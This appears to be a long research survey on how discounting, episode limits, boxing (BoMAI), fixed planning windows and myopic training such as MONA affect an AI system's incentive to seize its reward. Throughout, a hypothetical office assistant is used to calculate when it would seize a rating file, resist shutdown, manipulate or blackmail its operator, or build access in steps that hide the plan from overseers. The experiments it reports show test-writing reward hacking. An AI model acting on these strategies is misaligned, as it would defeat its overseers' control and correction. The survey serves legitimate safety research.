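*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead, even with unlimited compute. The paper distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which defines how well the agent has done, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to plan. With a perfect model, the only benefit of a lower guidance factor is less computation, but when the agent has estimated its model from limited data, a lower guidance factor often earns more reward, measured with the higher evaluation factor.

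The reason is overfitting. When γ is 0 and the rewards are known, only one policy can be optimal, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible version of the world, until almost all of them do. A far-sighted planner therefore has more ways to go wrong because of accidents in its data. Suppose the model rests on n samples of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the planner's loss is at most

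R·(γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + 2R/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)).

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ the guidance factor and R the largest reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. Raising γ reduces the first term, the loss from short-sightedness, and increases the second, the loss from errors in the model.

If Π is treated as fixed, the bound is smallest when the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) equals ¼√(2n/ln(2SAΠ/δ)). The best horizon therefore grows with the square root of n, the number of samples per state and action. With 10 states, 2 actions, all 1,024 policies, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a horizon of 10 steps is best at about 10,900 samples, and the full 100 steps is best at about 1.1 million.

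Real problems need less data than this worst case. Jiang and colleagues tested 1,000 random problems of the same size, using 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best guidance factor rose with the number of runs, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, below the evaluation factor of 0.99. They found the same pattern for UCT on a standard planning benchmark. An intermediate search depth gave the most reward at each of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts.

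A short horizon that developers choose because they have little data will not last. Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, which means planning with one part of the data and checking the result on the rest. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. A company that tuned its assistant this way would lengthen the assistant's horizon as it collected more data, without anyone deciding that the assistant should plan further ahead.

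*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that sets the planning horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much model error builds up around that state. An assistant using this method would plan far ahead in familiar parts of its work, but only briefly around the rating file while it had little experience of the file. A few months of maintaining the computer that holds the file could give it enough experience to plan further ahead there, which would remove that protection.

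If the model is accurate, the loss from a short horizon depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and of the effects of actions that keep this loss small. The loss is large when an assistant could seize its reward. At γ = 0.999, an assistant that plans five steps ahead without a value function gives up 314 of the 814 units of its own discounted reward that it could expect.

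### Making short-horizon learners pursue long-run reward

Another reason for developers to keep γ low is that deep reinforcement learning often becomes unstable when γ is close to 1. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, in runs of 1,000 steps. Performance peaked at about γ = 0.99, because the agent was too short-sighted at lower values and learning broke down at higher ones.

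Tessler and Mannor's remedy keeps γ fixed and changes the reward. The program records runs, compares their total undiscounted rewards, and trains a separate network to produce a substitute reward whose discounted sum ranks the runs in the same order. The agent learns only from the substitute. To prove that a suitable substitute exists for any γ above 0, Tessler and Mannor divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. At γ = 0.9, this multiplies a reward at step 100 by about 37,600. At γ = 0, no substitute can rank every run correctly, because the agent counts only the first reward and can't distinguish runs that start the same way but end differently.

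The substitute can reward early steps that lead to later gains. Tessler and Mannor show this in a small grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, or −0.5 in a puddle in the middle. Agents with γ below about 0.7 stayed in the puddle and scored −11 in total, against a best possible −6.5. With the substitute reward, even an agent that looks only one step ahead finds the exit. On Hopper at γ = 0.99, the score averaged over five training runs rose from about 3,200 to about 3,400. The method also helped at lower values of γ, where results varied more between runs, but it did not fix the instability above 0.99.

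An assistant with γ = 0.9 would otherwise accept at most five steps of unrewarded preparation for a seizure. If trained this way, it could pursue a seizure that takes far more steps, because the substitute reward could reward each one. The substitute reward is derived from the total reward of each run, which arrives through the reward channel. If one recorded run ended with the assistant in control of the file, that run would have the highest total, and later training would reward the steps that led there. An evaluator who knows only the assistant's γ would therefore underestimate how many steps of preparation it would take.

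Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose its own horizon. Their agent learns separate value estimates for ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 steps to unlimited. A small network weights the ten estimates according to the current state, and training adjusts the weights to predict total undiscounted reward. They tested it on three grid tasks in sequence:

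| Task | Effective horizons that worked best with a single fixed γ |
|---|---|
| Collect 40 scattered items | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach a goal worth 40 and avoid lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Reach a jackpot worth 36 before it disappears, then collect eight small rewards | 128 steps |

Over ten training runs, the agent earned between 36 and 40 of a possible 40 points on each task. It collected the jackpot in every run, including some in which it favoured a discount factor at which an ordinary agent missed it. On the third task, it gave most weight to a poor horizon in about half the runs and tended to miss some of the small rewards in those runs. The experiments used small tables of values rather than neural networks, so it is unclear how well the method scales.

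The fixed-γ experiments in the same paper also show that the best horizon grows as rewards become rarer and more spread out, and the reward from a seizure is about as rare and distant as rewards get. A company could not limit how far ahead this kind of assistant plans by giving it only tasks that need 16 steps, because training continues to update the estimates for longer horizons in the background. If a long plan once earned a high reward, training could shift the weight to those estimates.

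### The argument that long-range planning gains little

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that unpredictability limits the benefit of long plans, however capable the planner. Advanced weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods neither does better than the historical average. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in business and politics, where many people act and small causes can have large effects.

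As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if raw cognitive ability were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about AI systems, since it covers only the human range and many things besides ability decide who runs a company.

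Barak and Edelman claim that AI systems with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI systems with short-term goals, for instance to find security holes before an attacker does. They do not claim that AI systems with long-term goals are impossible. One reader objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. Forecasting also differs from planning. Weather returns to its average, but money, computing power and access to systems accumulate, and whoever holds more of them is better placed whatever happens next. In a later comment, Edelman replied that deterrence and coordination, which hold back ambitious people, could also hold back an AI system that was not much more capable than its opponents.

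Noise protects the rating file less if the assistant can recover from surprises. Suppose each step of preparation carries a 1% chance of an unforeseen event that exposes the attempt and gets the assistant switched off. At γ = 0.999, the longest preparation worth making falls from 587 steps to 53, much as if the assistant discounted more steeply, and better planning does not help if the events are unpredictable. If each surprise instead adds only ten steps of repair, a 100-step plan takes about 110 steps and remains well worth making. A planner with a value function is suited to the second case because it chooses afresh at each step and needs only to recognize a good position, not to foresee the whole route.

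Barak and Edelman also doubt that training would produce long-range planners. If a reward arrives only after H steps and each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of receiving it shrinks exponentially with H. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, about one attempt in 37,600 completes a 100-step plan. Learned values weaken this argument, since about one attempt in three completes the last ten steps, and training can work backwards from there. But this requires the assistant to be able to start near the end of the plan. Barak and Edelman note that a game program can return to any position, unlike an agent in the real world.

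They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and think long-term goals are unlikely to emerge from such training. Their example is a program that writes software and earns reward when its code passes a test. If it later writes the tests too, it could write a faulty one, accepting a low reward once to collect easy rewards afterward. They consider this worry unfounded because training rewarded each task separately. In a footnote, they concede that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect this to be easier to prevent than misalignment in a system meant to have such goals.

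A reply to *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on LessWrong suggests two ways long-term goals could still arise. One is that developers might lengthen the horizon themselves because the system tampers with short-term measures. If the assistant learned to write letters that please the employee but annoy the recipients, the company might start rating it on how the correspondence had gone a month later, which would reward it for planning a month ahead. This fits what Jiang and colleagues found for ordinary planning, since each step towards a longer horizon has a sensible motive.

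The same reply suggests that a system might acquire some long-term goal early in training and then perform well so that training leaves the goal unchanged. According to this argument, many long-term goals would lead to good performance for this reason, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would. As with Turner's counts of reward functions, the number of goals that would lead to good performance does not determine how likely training is to produce one of them. The system would also have to plan across all of its training while it was still learning, an ability much harder to acquire from short tasks than a tendency to collect passwords.

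## Agents designed with a short horizon: Boxed Myopic AI and the fixed-window planner

Barak and Edelman expect developers to favour short-term objectives because agents learn them more easily. Developers can also shorten an agent's horizon on purpose, so that the agent gains nothing by seizing its reward. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed such an agent, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). They proved, under important assumptions, that it eventually has no incentive to gain power over the outside world. Holtman proposed a simpler agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead.

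### An agent in a sealed room

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) maximizes its total reward in the current episode, which lasts m steps. At each step it displays text on a screen, and a human operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The operator and the computer are in a sealed room with one door. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

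In this room, the office assistant would have no use for an administrator's password. It can affect the rest of the building only through the operator, who has to leave the room to act for it, and by then the assistant has received every reward it takes into account.

Without the sealed room, the episode limit would not be enough to prevent a seizure. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the assistant works on the company's network as before. Honest work earns 0.5 per step, or 50 per episode. A seizure that takes 30 steps without reward and succeeds 90% of the time is worth 63. At those odds, the assistant would accept up to 44 steps of preparation, so the limit would not deter seizures that take less time than that. In the sealed room, the 30-step plan is worth nothing, because it depends on events outside and every reward after the door opens is 0.

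The room would not be enough without the episode limit, either. If the assistant counted rewards from later episodes, it could persuade the operator to tamper with the ratings after leaving, then collect perfect scores in the next episode. The assistant takes no steps while the room is empty, so even if the operator worked for a month, steep per-step discounting would not discourage the plan.

Rewards stop when the door opens, which connects the box to the short horizon. If they continued, the operator could leave at step 30, and the remaining 70 rewards could depend on what happened outside.

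Cohen and colleagues describe a room meant to block every known way for information to travel. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The computer is set into a wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

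BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses all of its actions in some episodes. The chance of such an episode rises with how much BoMAI expects to learn from it. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, this chance falls to zero over time, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen's 2019 post on an early draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, explains that BoMAI does not explore by itself because a curious enough agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a "weird cheat code" for reward.

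In the remaining episodes, BoMAI considers every possible plan and picks the best one. Its safety therefore doesn't depend on weak search, but no real computer could run the agent. Cohen expects a practical version to use something like Monte Carlo tree search, and he acknowledges that researchers would have to check whether the safety result still holds with that approximation.

### Rewards that someone could change later

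The argument so far depends on an episode's rewards being final once the episode is over, but the computer stores them in memory, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate". BoMAI has to learn what its reward depends on, and two models fit its experience equally well as long as nobody has altered the memory. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the episode. The 2022 argument that advanced agents would seize their reward rests on the same ambiguity between a rating and the record of it.

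An agent that acted on the second model could gain from influencing the outside world. It might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually puts a 1 in every memory cell where a reward is stored. The agent would still care only about the current episode's rewards, but under this model, events long after the episode can change those rewards.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory. They represent each model as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can write only on a tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use a second tape of unlimited length, but it can't output rewards. The first model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory is unlimited. The second model has to output the episode's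 rewards before the episode ends, so it must predict on the short tape what the operator will do after leaving.

Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to

β^Space / (S²·N_S), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S.

S is the number of states the machine has, N_S is the number of machines with S states, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The logarithm is there because doubling the number of states is as good as adding one memory cell. The 2020 version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalized only ℓ. At the start of each episode, BoMAI updates its models' weights using everything it has observed and plans with the most probable model.

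With β = 0.5, a model that needs 100 more cells than an otherwise equal one starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the two models always make the same predictions, no observation changes that ratio, and the penalty can settle the choice between them permanently. But if the larger model predicts even 1% better per episode, it overtakes the smaller one after about 7,000 episodes, so the penalty can only delay a more accurate model.

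### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The model in which the operator's entry is the reward is benign, unlike the one based on stored memory. They prove, in their Eventual Benignity theorem, that the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

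The proof combines three claims:

1. From some episode onwards, the model BoMAI plans with predicts the consequences of its actual behaviour almost perfectly. This follows from an earlier result by Hutter.
2. Any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more space than the true model of the world. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
3. From some episode onwards, the model BoMAI plans with needs no more space than the true one. A lemma shows that the probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

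If all three hold, a late model must be benign, because one that wasn't would have to be both larger than the true model and no larger than it.

The lemma's proof shows roughly how small β has to be. The third claim fails with a probability below 1% if the true model starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all the models that need more space. Nobody knows how much space the true model needs, so a developer could not calculate a safe β this way. The theorem also does not specify how many episodes must pass before BoMAI's models are benign.

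The argument depends mostly on the second claim. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone. The claim fails if information can leak out of the room and affect the rewards, because the true model would then not be benign, and it can't need more space than itself. The proof also assumes that the true model is among those BoMAI considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

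Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard. For each task, they took the above-median agent with the narrowest neural network and compared the network's width with the number of variables that describe the task. The width rose from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. The trend fits the assumption but is weak evidence for it. The network for one three-variable task had only 8 units, and the networks for the two largest tasks differ fourfold in width although both tasks have 24 variables. Moreover, the networks choose actions, whereas the assumption concerns models that predict the world. The researchers do not claim to have settled the question, and they say the next step is to compare a task with a larger one that contains it.

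The argument for the period before the models become benign is only informal. BoMAI should learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor's episodes could reinforce this. It should learn how the outside world works much later, since it never sees that world directly. By the time it could form plans involving the outside world, it should already expect no reward from them.

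### What the first critics said

Cohen's post offered prizes for good criticism, and one commenter argued that the theorem could be proved without the memory machinery, because whenever a false model changes what BoMAI does, the model makes a wrong prediction and loses probability, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted to avoid a proof that relies on the agent trying dangerous plans and finding that they fail. The commenter answered that things other than memory could cause the same trouble, and that the theorem rules these out only after they have failed. This seems right, and a guarantee of finitely many mistakes is reassuring only if none of them is catastrophic.

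Wei Dai, who won the largest prize, described a model that could make such a mistake. A short program might predict the operator by simulating a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings discover that their output steers BoMAI, predict accurately until they are trusted, and then use one false prediction to make BoMAI manipulate the operator. Cohen answered that this program has to do everything an honest predictor does and also simulate beings who plan a betrayal, so BoMAI should favor the honest predictor. Dai replied that describing a universe that produces clever predictors might take only a few lines of code, while writing a good predictor directly could take many more.

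The draft under discussion penalized computing time instead of memory. In a similar exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Cohen put the chance that programs of this kind would dominate the draft's version at about one in five and conceded the point. He has since replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty, but this doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the simulated beings could do most of their planning between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized.

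Other objections concern what BoMAI would do inside the room, where the theorem gives no protection. The operator is part of the reward channel, so the agent has a strong incentive to win the operator over. With the numbers used above, the assistant would spend up to 44 steps of a 100-step episode on persuasion that earns no reward at first. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis or something like it would be the best strategy, if episodes and answers were long enough. He worried more about an operator who leaves with a persuasive and harmful set of ideas and spreads them than about one in a trance.

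Cohen replied that the agent gains nothing from effects outside the room, and that an effect as surprising as a catastrophe is unlikely unless something is aiming for it. Designers could also learn from each failure, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator and can only end the episode. Dai objected that repeated adjustments give more chances to run into a catastrophic form of manipulation. The two did not settle the matter. A shorter episode would help with both worries because it leaves less time for persuasion.

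Because BoMAI gets zero reward once the door opens, it has an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Dai pointed out that if an operator described some symptoms and asked whether they needed emergency treatment, BoMAI would say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room. He suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, so that the agent gains nothing by prolonging the session. But the agent then loses no reward while it tries to persuade the operator, and it can spend almost the whole episode doing so.

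Christiano's main complaint was that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person but are not always good. Cohen and colleagues accept this but consider it a safe failure, which designers can correct by trial and error. An operator could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, becoming a better judge each time. They also suggest placing two agents in the room to argue for opposite answers, and making both lose if the door opens early. Without a room, either debater could gain by seizing power and settling the debate in its own favour.

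"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence", which proposes Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), treats blackmail as a particular concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call the threat off, since it doesn't care what happens outside. The paper's answer is that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This works against an open threat but does not help an operator who has unknowingly agreed to something harmful.

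Another commenter argued that the design's safety really comes from how easily the agent can manipulate its operator. An agent with an easy way to get full reward will not use harder ones, but if designers make the operator hard to manipulate, it may look for another way, such as using the computer's circuits to affect matter around it. Cohen disagreed about where the safety comes from, but accepted that the design fails if the agent can get out of the room this way.

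### Holtman's moving window

At every step, Holtman's short time horizon agent builds a model of the future that stops N steps from its current position, finds the best policy for that shortened future, and takes the policy's first action. Unlike Boxed Myopic AI, it uses no room or episodes. The window is written into the planner's code, whereas an agent trained to be myopic has whatever horizon its training produced.

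Holtman claims that the agent will never invest in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, which makes it easier for its overseers to work out what its actions could lead to. He also claims that a safe reward function is easier to write, because a mistake about the value of far-off events has no immediate effect on safety. He lists the short window's main weakness as another safety advantage, since human opponents could exploit it in an all-out fight.

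Suppose an assistant plans over a window of 20 steps. The company will switch it off at a known step, and the assistant could prevent this with some work that earns no reward. It ignores the shutdown until it is less than 20 steps away. With 15 steps to go, preventing the shutdown would save only five steps of reward, so the assistant will work on it for at most four steps. With nine steps to go, there is time for only nine steps of work. If the job takes ten steps or more, the assistant never starts it.

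Plans that pay off within the window remain attractive. The break-even limit is the one for an episode, with N in place of T, so with honest work at 0.5, unrewarded preparation and a 90% chance of success, the assistant accepts any plan of fewer than 0.44N steps. The difference is that the end of an episode comes closer, while the end of a window never does:

| Steps left in a 100-step episode | Longest preparation worth making in the episode | Same, with a 100-step moving window |
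|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 44 |
| 50 | 22 | 44 |
| 20 | 8 | 44 |
| 10 | 4 | 44 |

An agent with a moving window can put off collecting a single growing reward forever, but it doesn't put off this kind of seizure. Each step of delay replaces an expected reward of 0.9 with 0.5 inside the window, so if the plan is worth carrying out, the agent does best to start immediately.

A short window also makes the agent ignore the later consequences of a seizure, as the agent with a growing horizon does in its first few steps. Suppose the assistant can spend one step editing the rating file and then receive nine perfect ratings before the staff switch it off. With N = 10, the edit is worth 9 and honest work is worth 5. With N = 100, honest work is worth 50, so the assistant does not make the edit. Holtman's second benefit therefore has a drawback, because an agent that ignores mistakes about the distant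 future also ignores distant punishments.

The same paper also describes an agent that shuts down automatically after a set number of steps but plans as if it would keep running. The shutdown limits how long a harmful plan can continue, but it does not make long plans less attractive to the agent.

### A long route made of short plans

The first benefit Holtman claims is literally true, since the agent never starts a plan because of reward more than N steps away. But it can still complete a long route if each stage is worth taking for the reward it brings within N steps.

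Suppose the assistant has a window of 20 steps, and seizing the file requires ten levels of access to the company's computers. Each level takes five steps to gain, and the assistant's ratings are 0.05 lower at each of those steps. Each new level then makes it better at its ordinary job, which permanently raises its ratings by 0.02 per step. The assistant loses 0.25 in ratings while gaining the first level, then gains 0.30 over the other 15 steps of the window, so it goes ahead. If the levels didn't improve its ratings, it would never begin, because 50 steps of preparation are far beyond its limit of 8.

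The assistant does not plan to gain the second level right after the first, because only ten steps of the window would be left to benefit from it, and it would be giving up 0.25 in reward to gain 0.20. But once it has the first level, its window again reaches 20 steps ahead, and the second level is now worth gaining for the same reason as the first. After 50 steps it has all ten levels and a rating of 0.7. If one more step now gives it a 90% chance of controlling the file, seizing the file is worth 17.1 and honest work 14, so it seizes the file.

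For the first 35 steps, the assistant's plans do not include the seizure, and a reader would see only sensible decisions to get better at the job. The seizure first appears in the plan at the next step, early in the assistant's work on the eighth level, because the window now extends far enough past the seizure to make it worthwhile. By then the assistant is 15 steps from completing it. The window makes each plan easier to inspect, as Holtman says, but an overseer who wants an earlier warning has to look further ahead than the assistant does.

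A fixed episode of 20 steps would have stopped the assistant after the first level of access, because with 15 steps left the second is not worth gaining. This holds only if the assistant loses its new access when the episode ends. If it keeps the access, it gains one more level in each of the first eight episodes, then gains the last two and seizes the file in the ninth. BoMAI's operator can't be reset between episodes, so the operator's trust may similarly grow over many episodes and make persuasion quicker each time. Because of the door rule, that trust still gives the agent no reason to want anything done outside.

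## Training for one step at a time: hidden incentives and MONA

Holtman writes a short horizon into the agent's code. Developers who cannot do that can train the agent on immediate reward alone, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Suppose the company trains the office assistant this way, so that each rating influences only the action that earned it. An agent that weighed its options with γ = 0 would never use a step to get a password that brings better ratings later. But training produces habits, which may not match the γ in the training algorithm.

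### An action that pays now and costs later

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a learning program causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender might drive away the readers whose clicks it predicts badly. Its accuracy then rises because the remaining readers are easier to predict, although it has become no better at choosing articles. The researchers call the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the program would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would.

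In their test, the agent either cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An exact planner would cooperate at any γ above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained with γ = 0, so an agent passes if it mostly defects. The terms "cooperate" and "defect" come from the prisoner's dilemma and can mislead here, because cooperating, like the assistant's preparation for a seizure, gives up reward now for a better position later.

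A second test does the same for a program that only makes predictions. The program has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so 0 is the best guess for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces a later error.

Agents trained by ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. In the first test, the ordinary method was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. With γ at 0, only the reward on the same step counted, and the agents learned to defect.

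### How selection brought the later reward back

The failures began when the researchers added a second layer of learning. Population-based training, which developers use to tune training settings automatically, runs many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, and only the reward on the last step of the interval determined which learners were copied. Even so, large populations often ended up cooperating. Shorter intervals made this more likely because selection happened more often.

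Krueger and colleagues found two separate causes of cooperation. One is that selection operates over a longer time horizon than the learner does, so a learner that cooperated just before the scoring step receives the benefit at that step. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer that maximized the summed reward of the last T steps. Cooperation appeared whenever T was greater than 1.

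The other cause does not depend on looking ahead, and it explains why population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. The paper gives an example in which one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, the best score, and selection copies it over a neighbour. On the next step it earns −0.5, the worst score. Continuing the example by hand shows that defection never spreads beyond two agents and is gone after the fifth step, leaving all five cooperating again.

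The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Because it tends to repeat its actions, its estimate for defecting comes mostly from steps that followed a defection (−0.5), and its estimate for cooperating from steps that followed cooperation (0). In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and in longer runs it still did so after 50,000 steps. These failures depended on an artificial start, in which the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set the first state to "cooperated". Without this, the agent learned to defect in every run. The experiment shows that Q-learning can fail the test, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

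For the office assistant, selection is the more serious problem, because developers routinely train several versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose the company trains 100 copies, each of which learns only from the rating of its latest letter, and every 100 steps it replaces the copies with the lowest totals. An honest copy scores about 50. A copy that happens to gain control of the file after 30 steps without reward scores 70, so the company copies it. A planner would need a chance of success above 71% to find that plan worthwhile. Selection can spread the plan at much lower odds, because the copies that try it and fail are replaced. But selection can only spread a plan that some copy has already carried out, so long plans without intermediate rewards remain as hard to find as before.

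Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that whatever a learner gives up now benefits the next one to arrive. In the office example, an assistant would change buildings every day and leave its passwords behind. Swapping prevented cooperation in every Q-learning run. In the other experiments it brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

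Swapping did not help in a more elaborate simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to a type of reader raises their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see return more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those under selection caused more change than the others at the same accuracy, while below 60% they caused less. The simulation is built so that readers change even without selection, so it shows only that selection can speed up the change. Swapping probably failed because the copies of the service drifted apart, and what worked in one no longer suited another.

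### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent in the cooperation test has a single adjustable number and cannot reason. A more capable agent might forgo immediate reward for reasons of its own. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which only immediate reward shapes the agent, from myopic cognition, in which the agent cares only about the present. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

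The essay's test case is a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that multiplies the next episode's reward by a discount factor γ should press the button whenever γ is below 0.1. The goal is an agent that presses reliably, because one that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later. An agent that behaved well in training only to gain something afterwards would be making the same trade.

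Even an agent that cares only about the present might not press the button. If it believes that its predecessor reasoned the same way, then its own pressing is evidence that the predecessor pressed too. Pressing would then leave it with 1 − 10 = −9, its own gain minus the loss from its predecessor's press, and holding back would leave it with 0. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on might also hold back. Suppose that pressing reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. The agent does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step. An agent could also have a goal that concerns only the present and still be unsafe. The extreme case is the goal "do not press the button".

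These are arguments about how a very capable reasoner might decide, and no experiment supports them. One commenter on the essay thought that methods like REINFORCE would train reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas, and expected collusion mainly where developers select whole policies. The results of the cooperation test fit this view. Another commenter doubted that an agent like Boxed Myopic AI escapes the problem by planning with only its most probable model, since that model might place the agent in a simulation.

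### How MONA scores an action

An assistant that cares about nothing beyond the current letter is also not much use for long projects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") as a way to keep the short-sighted training and still get useful long-range behaviour. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers did not want and that needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone.

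Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the discounted sum of its present and later rewards. MONA instead trains it to choose, in each state, the action with the highest

rᴵ(now) + rᴬ(now).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, which rates how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing the action's results. In practice, the researchers record complete runs, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and then apply a standard learning algorithm.

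MONA is a depth-one search in which an overseer, either a person or another program, supplies the value function. The overseer does the long-range planning, and the agent learns long plans only if the overseer rates their individual steps highly.

Suppose the assistant could work on a password, which earns no rating, or answer a letter, which earns 0.5. With MONA, it learns to work on the password only if the overseer's approval of that step exceeds the approval of the letter by more than 0.5. Quantities in the break-even formula, such as the plan's length, chance of success and eventual payoff, no longer matter. Even the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that gave Holtman's paperclip agent an incentive to type a new reward function would not influence its decision under MONA. The protection therefore holds whether a seizure takes two steps or 200, which no positive discount factor achieves.

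Farquhar and colleagues also prove this in terms of incentives. An agent has an incentive to control some part of the world if a causal path runs from its action through that part to something the training maximizes. With ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, but with MONA they run only through the present state, reward and approval. Apart from the immediate reward, approval is thus the only part of the reward channel that the agent can still gain by influencing.

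The theorem is about what training encourages, so it does not rule out long-term aims that a model already has, for instance from the text it learned from or from a character its developers gave it. We need experiments on language models to find out whether they have goals that extend past the training episode.

Two further results show how the agent's performance depends on the approval. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If it equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent becomes optimal. That would be disastrous where seizing the reward is optimal, because the approval for each step towards the seizure would include the future reward from it.

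### Writing tests and judging loans

The researchers tested MONA in three small environments designed to encourage reward hacking. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward could influence the first action.

In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to solve it. The reward for the program is the share of those tests that it passes. Another copy of Gemini rates the tests for correctness and validity, but its instructions do not mention how well the tests should cover the problem. This rating has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program, so an agent trained in the ordinary way loses little reward by writing worse tests if they are easier for its program to pass.

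Models trained the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. These models earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The result held across ten training runs of each kind. Because the original model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They say this probably affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

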